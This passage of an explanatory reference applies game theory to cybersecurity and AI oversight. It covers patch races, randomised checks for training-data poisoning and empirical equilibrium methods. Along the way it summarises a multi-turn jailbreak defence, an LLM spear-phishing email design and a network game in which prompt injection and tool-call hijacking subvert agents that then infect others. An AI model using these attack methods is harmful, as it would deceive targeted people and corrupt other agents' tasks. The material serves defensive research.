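| 2 | 1 | 0 | 50% | 4 | 4 | 6 |

In the row for 1.2, the defender does better to stop short of full deterrence and accept that one flaw in six will lead to a compromise. Full deterrence would cost 3.6, which is less than the loss of 4 from doing nothing, but the last few units of discovery cost 1.2 each and save only slightly more than 1.

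Ebel and Mitra found that a strategic attacker generally raises the best level of security spending. They cite an older rule from the economists Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb, whose model has no strategic attacker and so leaves out the possibility that an attacker will give up. Under that rule, a defender should never spend more than about 37% of its expected loss, provided certain conditions hold. By contrast, the best spending in the table at a cost of 1 is 75% of the loss from doing nothing. In Ebel and Mitra's model, a small change in a system's initial weakness can also make the best budget jump, whereas in Majumdar and Chavan's model the budget changes gradually.

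A defender that can also buy faster repair does even better. At κ = 1.5, with each unit of repair rate costing 2, the best choice is a discovery rate of 1.09 and a repair rate of 1.63. The chance of compromise is still 33%, as in the table, but the average compromise lasts 0.61 units of time rather than 1, and the total cost falls from 3.83 to 3.03. As long as the defender invests in both capabilities and attacks continue, cheaper repair shortens compromises without making them rarer, so a security team that reported only the number of incidents would miss the benefit. Compromises don't become rarer because the defender responds to cheaper repair partly by spending less on discovery.

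Majumdar and Chavan also ran simulations, which closely matched the formulas. At the baseline, the attacker won 49.8% of the time, against a predicted 50%. The simulations drew their waiting times from the distributions that the model assumes, so they test the algebra but not the assumptions. The parameters in the numerical experiments are illustrative and not calibrated to attack data, so a real company could not treat the boundaries at 1 and 2 as actual prices.

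### How much depends on the assumptions

The assumption that waiting times are exponential doesn't affect the deterrence threshold, but it does affect what happens when the attacker isn't deterred. Suppose a scheduled audit finds the flaw after exactly one unit of time, instead of after one unit on average. The attacker then raises its effort from 1 to about 1.39 and wins 75% of the time instead of 50%. The deterrence threshold stays the same because the return on the attacker's first bit of effort depends only on the average time the defender takes to find the flaw. Repair times also affect the payoffs only through their average. If there is any chance that the defender's methods could never find the flaw, the average discovery time is infinite, and no budget that leaves that chance in place deters the attacker.

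The exponential model also treats r as constant, but r is rising. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that language models found under 20% of the flaws in the CyberGym benchmark at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026. Defenders use these models too. The deterrence condition is equivalent to (m/r)μ ≥ v/c, so it stays the same if both sides' searches speed up by the same factor. An attacker with a better model than the defender gains an advantage, but the defender can offset it by repairing flaws faster.

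Majumdar and Chavan assume that the two sides search independently. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) reports that separate searchers now find the same flaw more often, because different AI models increasingly find the same ones. If some flaws are easier to find for both sides in equal proportion, the odds in the race stay the same. The overlap becomes a problem when the defender has found a flaw but not yet removed it. Majumdar and Chavan's model doesn't treat that interval separately, because m covers both finding and removing a flaw.

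In practice, far more flaws are found than repaired. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of flaws that its Claude models find in open-source software. By 2 November 2026, the models had produced 37,966 candidates. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of these and confirmed 94%. Software maintainers had received 5,087 reports, some of them not reviewed by those firms, and had patched 629 flaws. In May, the same count stood at 1,596 reports and 97 patches, as quoted in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026). Between May and November, the patched share doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number of reports without a known patch tripled, from about 1,500 to about 4,460. Many of the reports are recent, so the eventual share may be higher.

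For a defender in this position, money spent on more searching is mostly wasted. If the defender finds flaws at a rate of 10 and patches them at a rate of 1, while the attacker searches at a rate of 1, the defender patches a flaw before the attacker finds it 45% of the time. Doubling the defender's rate of finding raises that to 48%, while doubling its rate of patching raises it to 61%. Anthropic says human review is the step that limits how many flaws it can report. Dividing scarce reviewers among many possible targets is a separate problem, and randomised checks are one answer to it.

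The wait for a patch may also have become more dangerous. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can turn public clues about a flaw into a working attack. A defender's discovery could then speed up the attacker's search, a possibility the model rules out. Anthropic is shortening the time before it publishes serious flaws from 90 days to 30, but it accepts that some flaws, such as those in critical infrastructure, take longer to fix. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) lists outages at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the US Federal Aviation Administration that suggest hurried patches are breaking systems. Majumdar and Chavan assume that each unit of speed costs the same. If each increase in speed costs more than the last, full deterrence is harder to justify.

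Deterrence also depends on the attacker seeing how much the defender has spent. When discovery costs 1 per unit, the defender's best choice is to deter, but deterrence is no longer an equilibrium if the attacker cannot see the spending. If the attacker stayed away, the defender would save money by cutting discovery back to the baseline, and the attacker would return. At the Nash equilibrium with hidden spending, the defender buys a discovery rate of only 1.78, the attacker wins one race in three, and the defender's total cost is 3.44, compared with 3 when spending is visible. A company can announce its testing budget, but a company that has spent nothing has just as much reason to announce one. Attackers may learn the actual level of spending by attacking, but this takes time and some of the attacks succeed.

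The defender must also know the attacker's payoffs. Suppose it pays 3 to deter an attacker with v = 4, but the real attacker has v = 6. The attacker searches anyway and wins 18% of the time, which brings the defender's total cost to 4.47. If the defender had known the real v, it would have bought a discovery rate of 2.67 instead of 4, for a total cost of 4.33. The defender can thus do better by spending less on discovery against a more determined attacker, because deterrence is no longer practical. In this example, the error adds only 0.14 to the defender's cost, even though the defender wrongly predicted that the attacker would not search.

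Mistakes about the form of the payoffs are more serious. An attacker that copies a customer database in the first minute already has all it wants, so faster repair does not deter it. If the prize is a lump sum of 4, the defender can deter the attacker only by raising the discovery rate m to 4. Another attacker might pay for its search as it goes, for example by renting computing power, and stop paying when the race ends. Early discovery by the defender then reduces the attacker's costs as well as its chances. With the paper's numbers, no discovery rate deters such an attacker, and the defender needs a repair rate of 4. A defender would have to know which kind of attacker it faces before dividing a budget between discovery and repair, and it cannot learn that from the model.

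### Committing to a reply within a conversation

*Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense* (Han and Zhu, 2025) applies the same leader-and-follower idea to a much smaller decision. The defender is a language model in conversation with someone attempting a jailbreak. In each round it commits to answering, refusing or redirecting. The attacker reads the reply before writing the next prompt, so the assumption that the follower observes the leader's move holds here. A jailbreak gives the attacker 1 and the defender −1, and every other outcome gives both 0.

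The defender has to think ahead. In Han and Zhu's example, an attacker asks the model to play a character called ExplodoBot. The model declines and offers a safety tip instead, which seems harmless. But the attacker then asks how ExplodoBot might explain smoke, which moves the conversation back toward a jailbreak. In principle, the defender could work backward from every possible ending to find the best reply at each point. But with these payoffs it can do no better than refuse everything, because there is no penalty for turning away an ordinary user. In Majumdar and Chavan's model, the defender has to pay for protection, so it faces a real choice.

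Nobody can enumerate all possible conversations, so Han and Zhu explore a sample of them with a search method from robot navigation. Their defence, the Purple Agent, simulates prompts that an attacker might try next. It stores those that would succeed, along with any that already have, and blocks new prompts that are very close to them in meaning. Han and Zhu define a local equilibrium as a state in which the current prompt fails and the average success rate of nearby prompts is below a small tolerance. This is weaker than a true equilibrium because a persistent attacker will find a nearby prompt that works even if only one in 50 does, which makes the average success rate just 2%.

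In tests on the model DeepSeek-V3, an attacker that concentrated on promising lines of attack averaged 79.0 jailbreaks in 200 rounds without the defence and 39.4 with it, over five runs. In shorter tests of 100 rounds, the reduction ranged from 20% for Llama-3.1-70B to 62% for DeepSeek-V3. Even with the defence, the results were far from an equilibrium in which the attacker gets nothing. Han and Zhu also infer that the defence leaves ordinary use mostly unaffected, but they base this on how few prompts it blocked during attacks, not on a test with harmless requests.

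## Randomised checks when there are too few reviewers

Language models now report suspected flaws faster than people can review them, so a defender has to decide which reports, datasets or systems to check. If the defender always checks in the same order of priority, an attacker who learns the order can aim at whatever comes last. Stackelberg security games model this problem. The defender has several targets and too few resources to cover them all, so it commits to covering each with a set probability. The attacker knows these probabilities but not which targets the defender will cover on a given day, and attacks the target with the highest expected gain.

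Kim, Choo and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation*, propose using these games to plan the oversight of AI. They give each player two payoffs for each target, one if the target is covered when attacked and one if it is not. Coverage helps the defender and hurts the attacker. In the inspection game, every inspection lowered the defender's payoff, but here the defender already has its reviewers and only decides where to send them.

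### One reviewer and two targets

Suppose a company has two sources of training data and one reviewer, who can check only one source. An attacker can slip harmful examples into one of the two. An unchecked attack is worth 8 to the attacker on source A and 4 on source B, and a checked attack is worth 0. If the reviewer checks A with probability c and B with probability 1 − c, an attack on A is worth 8(1 − c) on average and an attack on B is worth 4c.

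The attacker will choose whichever is larger. Raising c makes A less attractive and B more attractive, so the defender minimises the attacker's gain by making the two equal. Setting 8(1 − c) = 4c gives c = 2/3.

| Checks on A | Checks on B | Gain from attacking A | Gain from attacking B | Attacker's best gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 2/3 | 1/3 | 8/3 | 8/3 | 8/3 |

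Splitting the reviewer's time evenly is no better than ignoring B. With the same reviewer, the best plan cuts the attacker's gain by a third, to about 2.67.

The same method works for longer lists. To limit the attacker's gain from a source worth v to E, the defender needs coverage of (v − E)/v on that source. The defender lowers E until all the reviewers are in use. A third source worth 2 would get no checks, because the attacker can already gain 2.67 elsewhere. A third source worth 3 would get about 6% of the checks, and the attacker's gain would rise to 2.82.

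### Proposed uses in AI oversight

The first use Kim and colleagues propose is checking training data for poisoning, as in the example. They cite research in which about 250 poisoned examples were enough to compromise a model, even as models and datasets grew. A reviewer who sampled 1% of a dataset uniformly at random would expect to see two or three of the 250. The poisoner acts before the reviewer, but the game still applies if the company had already fixed its rule for choosing checks and the poisoner has learned something about it. Kim and colleagues accept that a poisoner would rarely know the whole rule. As a precaution, they assume it does, since a plan that works against a poisoner who knows the whole rule should also work against one who knows only part of it.

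They also propose dividing reviewers among fields such as coding, where a model may fail often but do little harm, and medicine, where failures may be rarer and more harmful. A third proposal is to decide which of several models should handle each task. In these last two proposals, the "attacker" may be a person or the worst failure that could happen. Randomising is worthwhile against an opponent who adapts, but planning for the worst failure can waste effort, because ordinary failures are no more likely where there are fewer checks. If errors were equally common in sources A and B and caused the company losses of 8 and 4 respectively, the reviewer should always check A. The average loss per error would then be 2, compared with 2.67 under the randomised plan.

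Kim and colleagues report no experiments and list several obstacles. A company would have to estimate how much harm each piece of data could do, and the people who label data might collude. The tasks given to a language model also don't form a fixed list of targets. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) points to another limit, which is that the cost of inspection in security games doesn't grow with the number of attackers. A company worried about a thousand data labellers, any of whom might cheat, faces a different problem. Finding the best commitment is computationally hard even with two followers.

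### When committing first helps

A player who can commit to a strategy first does at least as well as in a simultaneous game, provided that the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour, because the leader could always commit to its Nash equilibrium strategy. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2014) gives this example, with the row player's payoff first, to show that the leader sometimes does much better.

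| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Down | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

Up always earns the row player 1 more than Down, so when both move at once, the row player chooses Up, the column player chooses Left, and each gets 1. If the row player can commit to tossing a coin between Up and Down, Left and Right become equally good for the column player. If the column player then chooses Right, the row player averages 2.5.

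In many security games, however, committing doesn't require a different strategy. Korzhyk and colleagues prove that the best commitment is also a Nash equilibrium strategy if the attacker hits one target and any guard who can cover a group of targets can also cover just part of it. The reviewer in the example should therefore check A two-thirds of the time whether or not the attacker knows the probabilities. This helps defenders because they seldom know how much an attacker has observed. Hidden investment in discovery and repair undermined deterrence because the defender was tempted to save money, but here the defender has no money to save. Commitment can still raise the defender's payoff, because it may change which target the attacker chooses.

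The defender's best strategy may depend on whether it commits first or moves at the same time as the attacker. This can happen when guards must cover targets in fixed bundles, as air marshals do when they fly out and back, or when the attacker can hit several targets at once. In one of Korzhyk and colleagues' examples, a defender with one guard faces an attacker who hits two of three targets. The defender loses 11 from an attack on the first target if it is unguarded and 10 if it is guarded. An attack on either of the others causes a loss of 3 if the target is unguarded and nothing if it is guarded. With simultaneous moves, the defender never guards the first target, because a guard there reduces the loss by only 1. The attacker always hits it, and the defender loses 12.5 on average. A defender who commits first guards the first target two-thirds of the time, which steers the attacker to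 the other two and cuts the average loss to 5. An attacker running many AI agents in parallel could well be able to hit several targets at once.

### What airport patrols showed

Police at Los Angeles International Airport have used ARMOR, software based on a security game, since August 2007 to randomise road checkpoints and the routes of bomb-sniffing dogs. *Using Game Theory for Los Angeles Airport Security* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2009) describes the software, which gives more weight to more important targets and lets officers override its schedules.

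*A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems* (Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2010) assembles the evidence on whether ARMOR works. In calculations with the game's own payoffs, three dog teams on ARMOR's schedule protected the airport better than six teams assigned uniformly at random. This comparison assumes that attackers have the payoffs that security experts estimated and respond to them perfectly. Laboratory experiments relaxed the assumption of perfect responses by having volunteers play attackers who tried to get gold guarded by pirates. The volunteers' pay depended on their results. ARMOR's schedules for the guards beat uniform randomisation in every condition, including one in which the volunteers saw nothing of the defence. But volunteers in a laboratory may not behave like people planning an attack on an airport.

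The evidence from the airport is harder to interpret. In January 2009, police found firearms in seven stops at checkpoints, and according to *Security Applications* by Pita, Bellamane and colleagues, police reported more arrests for offences such as drug violations and concealed weapons. But the airport had changed more than its schedule. Before ARMOR, police ran one checkpoint a day in a fixed, repeating sequence. Afterwards, a larger budget paid for several, which officers moved during the day. More checkpoints would probably have led to more arrests under any schedule, and simply abandoning the fixed sequence may account for much of the rest of the increase.

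None of this measures deterrence. As Taylor and colleagues explain, that would require knowing how many attacks the patrols prevented. Arrest counts are also ambiguous, since a patrol that deterred offenders would make fewer arrests. Pita, Bellamane and colleagues add that security agencies keep their data secret, that switching the system off for a trial could endanger travellers, and that researchers can't control the number of planned attacks. An AI company could avoid some of these problems by planting poisoned examples in its own data and counting how many its reviewers find. It would learn how well the checks detect poisoning, but not how many poisoners they deter.

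### Ties and imperfect attackers

Now suppose the company loses 6 from a successful attack at source A and 30 from one at source B. The best plan is still to check A two-thirds of the time, because that plan depends on the attacker's payoffs. It leaves the attacker indifferent between the sources, but the company loses 2 on average from an attack on A and 20 from an attack on B. If both sides moved at once, the attacker would choose B one time in six at equilibrium, and the company would lose 5 on average. The usual solution for a defender who commits, called a strong Stackelberg equilibrium, assumes that the attacker chooses A, so the company loses only 2 on average.

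The standard defence of this assumption is that the company can break the tie itself. If it checks A 65% of the time and B 35%, the attacker earns 2.8 from A and 2.6 from B. A rational attacker then strictly prefers A, and the company's expected loss rises only from 2 to 2.1.

*Pure or Unstable* (Bulinski, White and Nguyen, 2026) proves that such fragile ties are the normal case. If the payoffs of the leader (here the defender) are random draws from a continuous distribution, then with probability 1 its best commitment is either a single fixed choice or a mixture at which another reply, equally good for the follower (the attacker), would hurt the leader. While the attacker's reply stays the same, the defender's expected payoff changes linearly as it shifts probability between its options. The defender therefore does best to keep shifting until only one option is left or it reaches a mixture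 at which the attacker is about to switch. Zero-sum games don't have this problem, because when the attacker is indifferent between two targets, so is the defender.

Moving slightly away from the switching point works only if the attacker notices small differences in payoff. Quantal response is a model of attackers who may not. They choose better options more often, but not always. In the usual version, the probability of attacking target j is

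exp(λUⱼ) / Σₖ exp(λUₖ)

where Uⱼ is the attacker's expected payoff from target j and the sum runs over all the targets. The number λ measures how precisely the attacker chooses. At λ = 0 it picks at random, and as λ grows it approaches a perfect best response. With even checks on A and B, which offer the attacker 4 and 2, it chooses A 88% of the time if λ = 1 and 99.8% if λ = 3.

A quantal Stackelberg equilibrium is the defender's best commitment against an attacker of this kind. For λ = 1, the company should check A only 41% of the time and B 59%, which makes B so unattractive that the attacker chooses it 4% of the time. The table gives the company's expected loss under three plans.

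| Checks on A / B | Perfect attacker, ties in the company's favour | Attacker with λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 67% / 33% | 2.0 | 11.0 |
| 65% / 35% | 2.1 | 9.9 |
| 41% / 59% | 3.5 | 3.9 |

The last plan leaves the company about 1.5 worse off if the attacker is perfectly rational, but about 7 better off if the attacker makes mistakes.

Rahman, Sayed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Best Response*, tested this idea on cyber deception, in which a defender places decoys on a network, hoping an attacker will mistake one for a real machine. They simulated networks of 8 and 16 machines with payoffs derived from real software flaws. The larger network had duplicates, including three copies of one vulnerable server, so ties were common. In the main game, the standard plan had a predicted payoff of −76.92 for the defender, assuming the attacker broke ties in the defender's favour. Against quantal attackers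 its payoff was about −77.4, and plans designed for quantal attackers did better by 0.03 to 0.49.

Those gains are tiny, but they depend on how differently the tied targets affect the defender. When Rahman and colleagues scored the same flaws on an older severity scale, the defender's payoff under the standard plan was about −80 instead of the expected −63, while the quantal plan for λ = 2 yielded −65.5 against the attacker it was designed for. At Los Angeles airport, by contrast, Taylor and colleagues found that how attackers broke ties made little difference to the value of the dog patrols. Rahman and colleagues also report gains of 46% to 175% from runs that varied the payoffs, but these percentages are hard to interpret because the zero point of a payoff scale is arbitrary.

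A defender may also be wrong about λ or about how the attacker chooses targets. The quantal plans beat the standard one in all 144 combinations of network, scoring scale, assumed λ and true λ. A single plan designed for λ = 2 also did better against attackers with a different pattern of random error and against ones who settled for any target that was good enough. It did worse, by 0.12 to 0.24, against attackers who usually or always picked one best target. All of these attackers were simulated, and none were people or language models. Rahman and colleagues take their realistic range for λ, 0.5 to 2, from experiments with people in other games. That is a weak guide because λ depends on the units of the payoffs, and doubling every payoff has the same effect as doubling λ.

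### When the players choose prompts

Quantal response treats an attacker's errors as random noise around a calculation. A language model's choices depend on its instructions, and two models by Quanyan Zhu treat those instructions as the player's strategy. *Reasoning and Behavioral Equilibria in LLM-Nash Games* (Zhu, 2025) describes a game in which each player picks a prompt, and a fixed language model turns the prompt and the player's information into probabilities over actions. An LLM-Nash equilibrium is a pair of prompts where neither player would gain by switching to another available prompt. If the list of prompts is finite and players may choose among them at random, Nash's theorem guarantees that an equilibrium exists.

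Against a fixed opponent, a player can't do better by choosing a prompt than by choosing actions directly, because there may be patterns of action that no prompt can produce. Zhu gives the example of rock-paper-scissors where each player has two prompts. With one pair of prompts, the first player chooses paper 60% of the time and the second chooses it 40% of the time, instead of the one-third that ordinary equilibrium requires. Zhu miscalculates the payoffs. The correct payoffs are all 0, so every pair of prompts is an equilibrium. The example still supports the main point, because a first player who could choose actions freely would respond to an opponent playing 40% paper by always choosing scissors, and neither of its prompts produces this.

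*LLM-Stackelberg Games* (Zhu, 2025) applies the idea to spear-phishing, which is fraud through messages tailored to one person. Here the attacker moves first. It fills in a template that sets the email's tone, supposed sender, request and pretext, and a language model writes the message. In the example, a professor gets an email that appears to come from a research funder and demands a missing document by 5 p.m. The recipient, also a language model, chooses a prompt for judging whether the email is genuine, then clicks the link or ignores it.

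The attacker doesn't know how the recipient reasons, so it works from a conjecture, for example that the recipient is sensitive to deadlines or defers to authority. In a conjectural equilibrium, the attacker's prompt would be the best choice if the conjecture were true, and the conjecture is the closest available match to how the recipient responds to the emails the prompt produces. The recipient may also form a conjecture about the attacker's strategy, but the formal definition doesn't require one.

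A conjecture can pass this test and still be badly wrong about emails the attacker never sends. Suppose the recipient clicks on 27% of deadline emails and would click on 40% of payroll emails, but the attacker believes the payroll rate is only 10%. The attacker keeps sending deadline emails, sees the 27% it expected, and has no reason to revise its beliefs. This is a conjectural equilibrium but not an ordinary Stackelberg equilibrium, because an attacker who knew the true click rates would switch to payroll emails.

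Neither of Zhu's papers reports an experiment. In the phishing example, Zhu assumed for illustration that the attacker's model writes the intended email with probability 0.94 and the recipient clicks with probability 0.27, which gives a success rate of 25.4%. The options listed for the attacker's template combine into 36 prompts. A researcher could test the example by running each of these against each of the recipient's prompts, recording how often the recipient clicks, and looking for an equilibrium in the resulting table.

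## Solving a game that exists only as a simulator

No formula gives the probability that a language model will click on a phishing link, so researchers have to estimate it by running the model repeatedly and counting the clicks. The same problem arises on a larger scale when one trained program defends a network of hundreds of machines against another. Nobody can write down a formula for the defender's payoff, but researchers can run the contest in a simulator and record the result.

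Empirical game-theoretic analysis builds a game from simulator runs. As Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald explain in *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (2024), the analyst chooses some strategies for each player, simulates each combination many times and enters the average payoffs in a table. The table is an ordinary game, so standard methods can find an equilibrium. In a network game, each strategy is a policy, a complete rule for choosing actions based on what the player has observed so far. The policy is often a trained neural network.

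Ten policies per side make 100 pairs to simulate, and 20 make 400. Each pair needs several runs because chance affects the result. The number of possible policies is effectively unlimited, so the analyst also has to choose which ones to include.

### Adding one best response at a time

Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a method called policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which lets the game itself suggest the next policy. In its simplest form, it starts with a few policies for each player and repeats three steps:

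1. Simulate every new pair of policies and enter the average payoffs in the table.
2. Compute an equilibrium of the table.
3. For each player, train a new policy to do as well as possible against the opponent's equilibrium mixture, and add it to that player's pool.

The loop stops when neither player's new policy does better than that player's current mixture. In a rock-paper-scissors example, a win is worth 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0, and both players start with only rock.

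| Moves in each pool | Equilibrium of the table | Best response among all moves | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | Both play rock | Paper | 1 |
| Rock, paper | Both play paper | Scissors | 1 |
| Rock, paper, scissors | Each move one-third of the time | None does better | 0 |

With only rock available, the players draw, but either could gain 1 by switching to paper. Once paper is in their pools, both play it, because it beats rock and draws against itself. Either player could then gain 1 by switching to scissors. Exploitability, the most any player could gain by deviating, stays at 1 until the pools contain all three moves, and then drops to 0.

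In some games, exploitability rises as the analyst adds strategies. Wellman and colleagues give an example with four strategies in which adding them in numerical order produces exploitabilities of 3, 4, 5 and finally 0. Adding best responses instead would have found the equilibrium after one step, because the fourth strategy is the best response to the first. In general, though, an analyst who stops early can't assume that the latest equilibrium is better than the one before.

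Keeping the old policies is important because a player who trained only against the opponent's latest move would cycle forever from rock to paper to scissors, much as attacker and defender models can in self-play. Step 3 can also fail. If training had missed scissors, the loop would have stopped at paper with a measured exploitability of 0, when the true value was 1.

The second row of the table also shows how this differs from watching agents interact. Two players who had settled on paper would draw every round, so a transcript of a thousand rounds would look stable. The weakness appears only when someone simulates scissors, which neither player is using, and compares the payoffs. Free-form simulations usually have no payoffs to compare. Wellman and colleagues similarly consider agent-based modelling, a simulation tradition from the social sciences, too flexible on its own, because modellers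 can produce almost any outcome by choosing suitable behaviours.

### A network of language-model agents

*Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games* (Lanier, Farmer and Vorobeychik, 2026) applies PSRO to a network whose machines host language-model agents. Its Agentic Network Security Game extends *CyGym* (Lanier and Vorobeychik, 2025), an earlier simulator of ordinary computers. In CyGym, an attacker scans devices and runs exploits based on a US government database of software flaws. The defender can look for unusual traffic, restore a device to a saved state, update its software or disconnect it. The defender earns the value of the jobs its devices complete, minus the attacker's gains from compromised devices and a penalty for its own actions. Restoring a device interrupts its work, so the defender can't do this all the time.

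In the new game, the attacker tries to change an agent's goals instead of breaking into its machine. For each injection, the attacker chooses a target, a goal and one of two channels. The first channel, prompt injection, adds the attacker's goal to the agent's real task, which still finishes normally, so there is little to notice. The second hijacks a tool call the agent was going to make, which does more damage but is easier to detect because the legitimate output never arrives. A subverted agent can also put instructions in its own output and infect the agents that read it.

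The defender can audit an agent, prompt it again, reset it or isolate it. Resetting restores good behaviour but erases the agent's accumulated context. Isolation stops the infection from spreading but cuts the agent off from other agents. Audit signals are noisy, but clearer when the attacker's goal is more valuable. The attacker can't see resets, so it has to probe agents to learn which ones are still compromised.

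The attacker gains the value of the goals that subverted agents carry out, and the defender loses the value of its corrupted work. The game isn't zero-sum because these amounts can differ. For example, a rival may gain far more from a stolen document than the owner loses. Each player chooses a policy without seeing the other's, so the relevant solution is a Nash equilibrium rather than a Stackelberg equilibrium.

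### Which payoff errors matter

Filling in the payoff table takes most of the computation needed to solve such a game. Lanier and colleagues simulate only some strategy pairs and predict the rest with a model trained on every payoff measured so far. Some of these predictions will be badly wrong, so the researchers needed to work out when an error can affect the equilibrium.

*A Generalised Method for Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (Tuyls, Perolat and colleagues, 2018) proves the standard result that if no payoff in the table is off by more than ε, the table's equilibrium has exploitability of at most 2ε in the true game. The factor is 2 because the table may overstate the value of a player's current strategy by ε and understate the value of an alternative by the same amount.

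This bound treats every entry alike. But a defender comparing two policies cares only about their average payoffs against the attacker's mixture, and an attack that the attacker never uses has no weight in that average. Suppose payoffs run from 0 to 1, and the attacker uses three policies with probabilities 0.9, 0.1 and 0. If the defender's payoffs against them are off by up to 0.02, 0.1 and 0.5, the weighted error is at most

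0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.1 + 0 × 0.5 = 0.028

The defender can therefore gain at most 0.056 by deviating. The standard bound, which is twice the largest error, equals 1. That covers the whole payoff range, so the bound is uninformative.

The attacker's own payoff from the third policy still matters, because the attacker may be wrong to avoid that policy if the table understates what it earns against the defences in use. The entries that need to be accurate are those in which at least one of the two policies is used at equilibrium. In a 21-by-21 table, that is 80 of the 441 entries if each player uses two policies, but 360 if each uses 12.

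Nobody knows in advance which policies the equilibrium will use. The method, Regret-Weighted Payoff Sampling (RWPS), estimates this by solving 32 plausible versions of the table, each drawn from the model's predictions and their uncertainty. It averages each player's equilibrium probabilities across the versions and shifts them slightly toward an even mixture, so that no policy drops out completely. The score for an unsimulated pair is

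(defender policy's probability) × (attacker policy's probability) × (uncertainty of the prediction)

RWPS usually simulates the pair with the highest score, but 15% of the time it picks a pair at random. Lanier and colleagues prove that the method needs some randomness to guarantee that it eventually finds the equilibrium. The prediction model can fail to distinguish two policies that behave very differently, so a fixed rule that relied on the model might never test the dangerous one.

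### How well the sampling works

Lanier and colleagues ran their main experiments on invented games whose true payoffs are known, which let them measure exploitability exactly. In one game, each policy has a hidden quality that determines its payoffs, and the prediction model receives a description that reflects this quality. In the other, Colonel Blotto, each player divides five soldiers among three battlefields. Over twelve rounds of PSRO, each side's pool grew from 3 to 14 policies. The table shows final exploitability as a fraction of the payoff range, averaged over 16 repetitions.

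| Method | Simulator runs allowed | Hidden-quality game | Colonel Blotto |
|---|---|---|---|
| RWPS | 256 | 0.024 | 0.082 |
| Minimum-regret-first search | 256 | 0.091 | 0.222 |
| Information-gain search | 256 | 0.113 | 0.276 |
| Random pairs, no prediction model | 256 | 0.113 | 0.293 |
| Progressive sampling | 256 | 0.223 | 0.627 |
| Every pair simulated | 784 | 0.036 | 0.045 |

Minimum-regret-first search tests deviations from the pair that appears most stable so far, and information-gain search chooses the run expected to provide the most information. Progressive sampling is designed to make the whole table accurate. One version starts with 294 runs per pair, which made it useless with this budget. When Lanier and colleagues gave progressive sampling enough runs to cover a fixed table 100 times, its better versions did about as well as RWPS.

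Lanier and colleagues describe the budget as 5% of the table per round. Over twelve rounds, that adds up to 64 of the final 196 pairs, or about a third. On the hidden-quality game, RWPS did about as well with this budget as simulating every pair, and its small lead could be chance. On Colonel Blotto, where most of the table matters, simulating every pair was clearly better. About 62% of the improvement over random sampling came from the prediction model and the rest from the choice of pairs.

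RWPS's lead over minimum-regret-first search may be less reliable than it appears in the table. In a separate comparison on the hidden-quality game with five repetitions, RWPS reached 0.045 and minimum-regret-first search reached 0.053. When the policy descriptions were pure noise, RWPS did slightly worse than minimum-regret-first search, at 0.060.

The tests on the two cyber-defence simulators were much smaller. In CyGym, each player had six policies, and 25 of the 36 pairs were already in the table, which left 11 to simulate. In the agentic game, each player had seven policies, and 36 of the 49 pairs were known, which left 13. After simulating one new pair in each game, RWPS reached the lowest exploitability that any method achieved. Random sampling and minimum-regret-first search needed most of the remaining pairs to reach the same level.

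On the agentic game, a version of RWPS that chose pairs at random had an exploitability of about 21,100 after one new pair, 18,800 after two and 15,700 after three, and matched the full method only after four. Progressive sampling stayed at about 197,000. These figures are in the game's own payoff units, so they can't be compared with the fractions in the table above. On CyGym, choosing pairs at random worked almost as well as choosing them by score, so most of the benefit there came from the predictions.

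These tests have two limitations. First, Lanier and colleagues found that their neural network predicted the missing payoffs in the agentic game worse than a simple average did, so they replaced it there with a model that estimates how well each policy does in general. A new game might need a similar change, but an analyst could not easily check this without the missing payoffs. Second, exploitability on both simulators counts only deviations to the six or seven policies in the pool, so it would miss a profitable policy outside the pool, like scissors in the earlier example.

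### What the certificate covers

Lanier and colleagues report that their bounds on exploitability are four to six times tighter than the standard one. Across 240 runs on the invented games, the standard bound was typically 11.4 times the actual exploitability, and their best bound was 2.3 times. They also write in their conclusion that these bounds "need no access to the true payoffs", but the formulas behind the comparison contain the true payoffs. These formulas explain why the method works, but an analyst can't use them to judge how good a new solution is.

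A separate certificate, computed from simulated payoffs alone, puts an upper bound on what either player could gain by switching to another policy in the pool. The bound holds with a chosen confidence, such as 95%. To avoid missing a profitable deviation, the calculation assigns the maximum possible payoff to every alternative that hasn't been simulated, then adds a margin for random variation in the simulated payoffs. The certificate applies only to the equilibrium the method returned, and it requires simulated payoffs for every pair of policies that the two players use in that equilibrium.

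The certificate held in all 48 test runs, but it was very loose. It averaged about 0.94 on two of the invented games and 0.52 on Colonel Blotto, while the actual exploitability averaged between 0.017 and 0.062. More runs per pair would tighten it, but RWPS needs many more runs to prove that a solution is good than to find one. For a game in which 80 entries matter, a certificate of 0.25 would take 1,280 runs, and one of 0.05 would take 32,640, about 18 times as many as Lanier and colleagues used to simulate the whole table.

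Even a tight certificate would not cap the defender's losses, because the game isn't zero-sum and a deviation that gains the attacker nothing can still greatly harm the defender. In the inspection game from the start of this reference, exploitability at equilibrium is exactly 0, and the defender loses 1 per round. If the attacker then attacked every time, it would still break even, but the defender's average loss would rise to 6.4 per round.

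### From the payoff table to a real network

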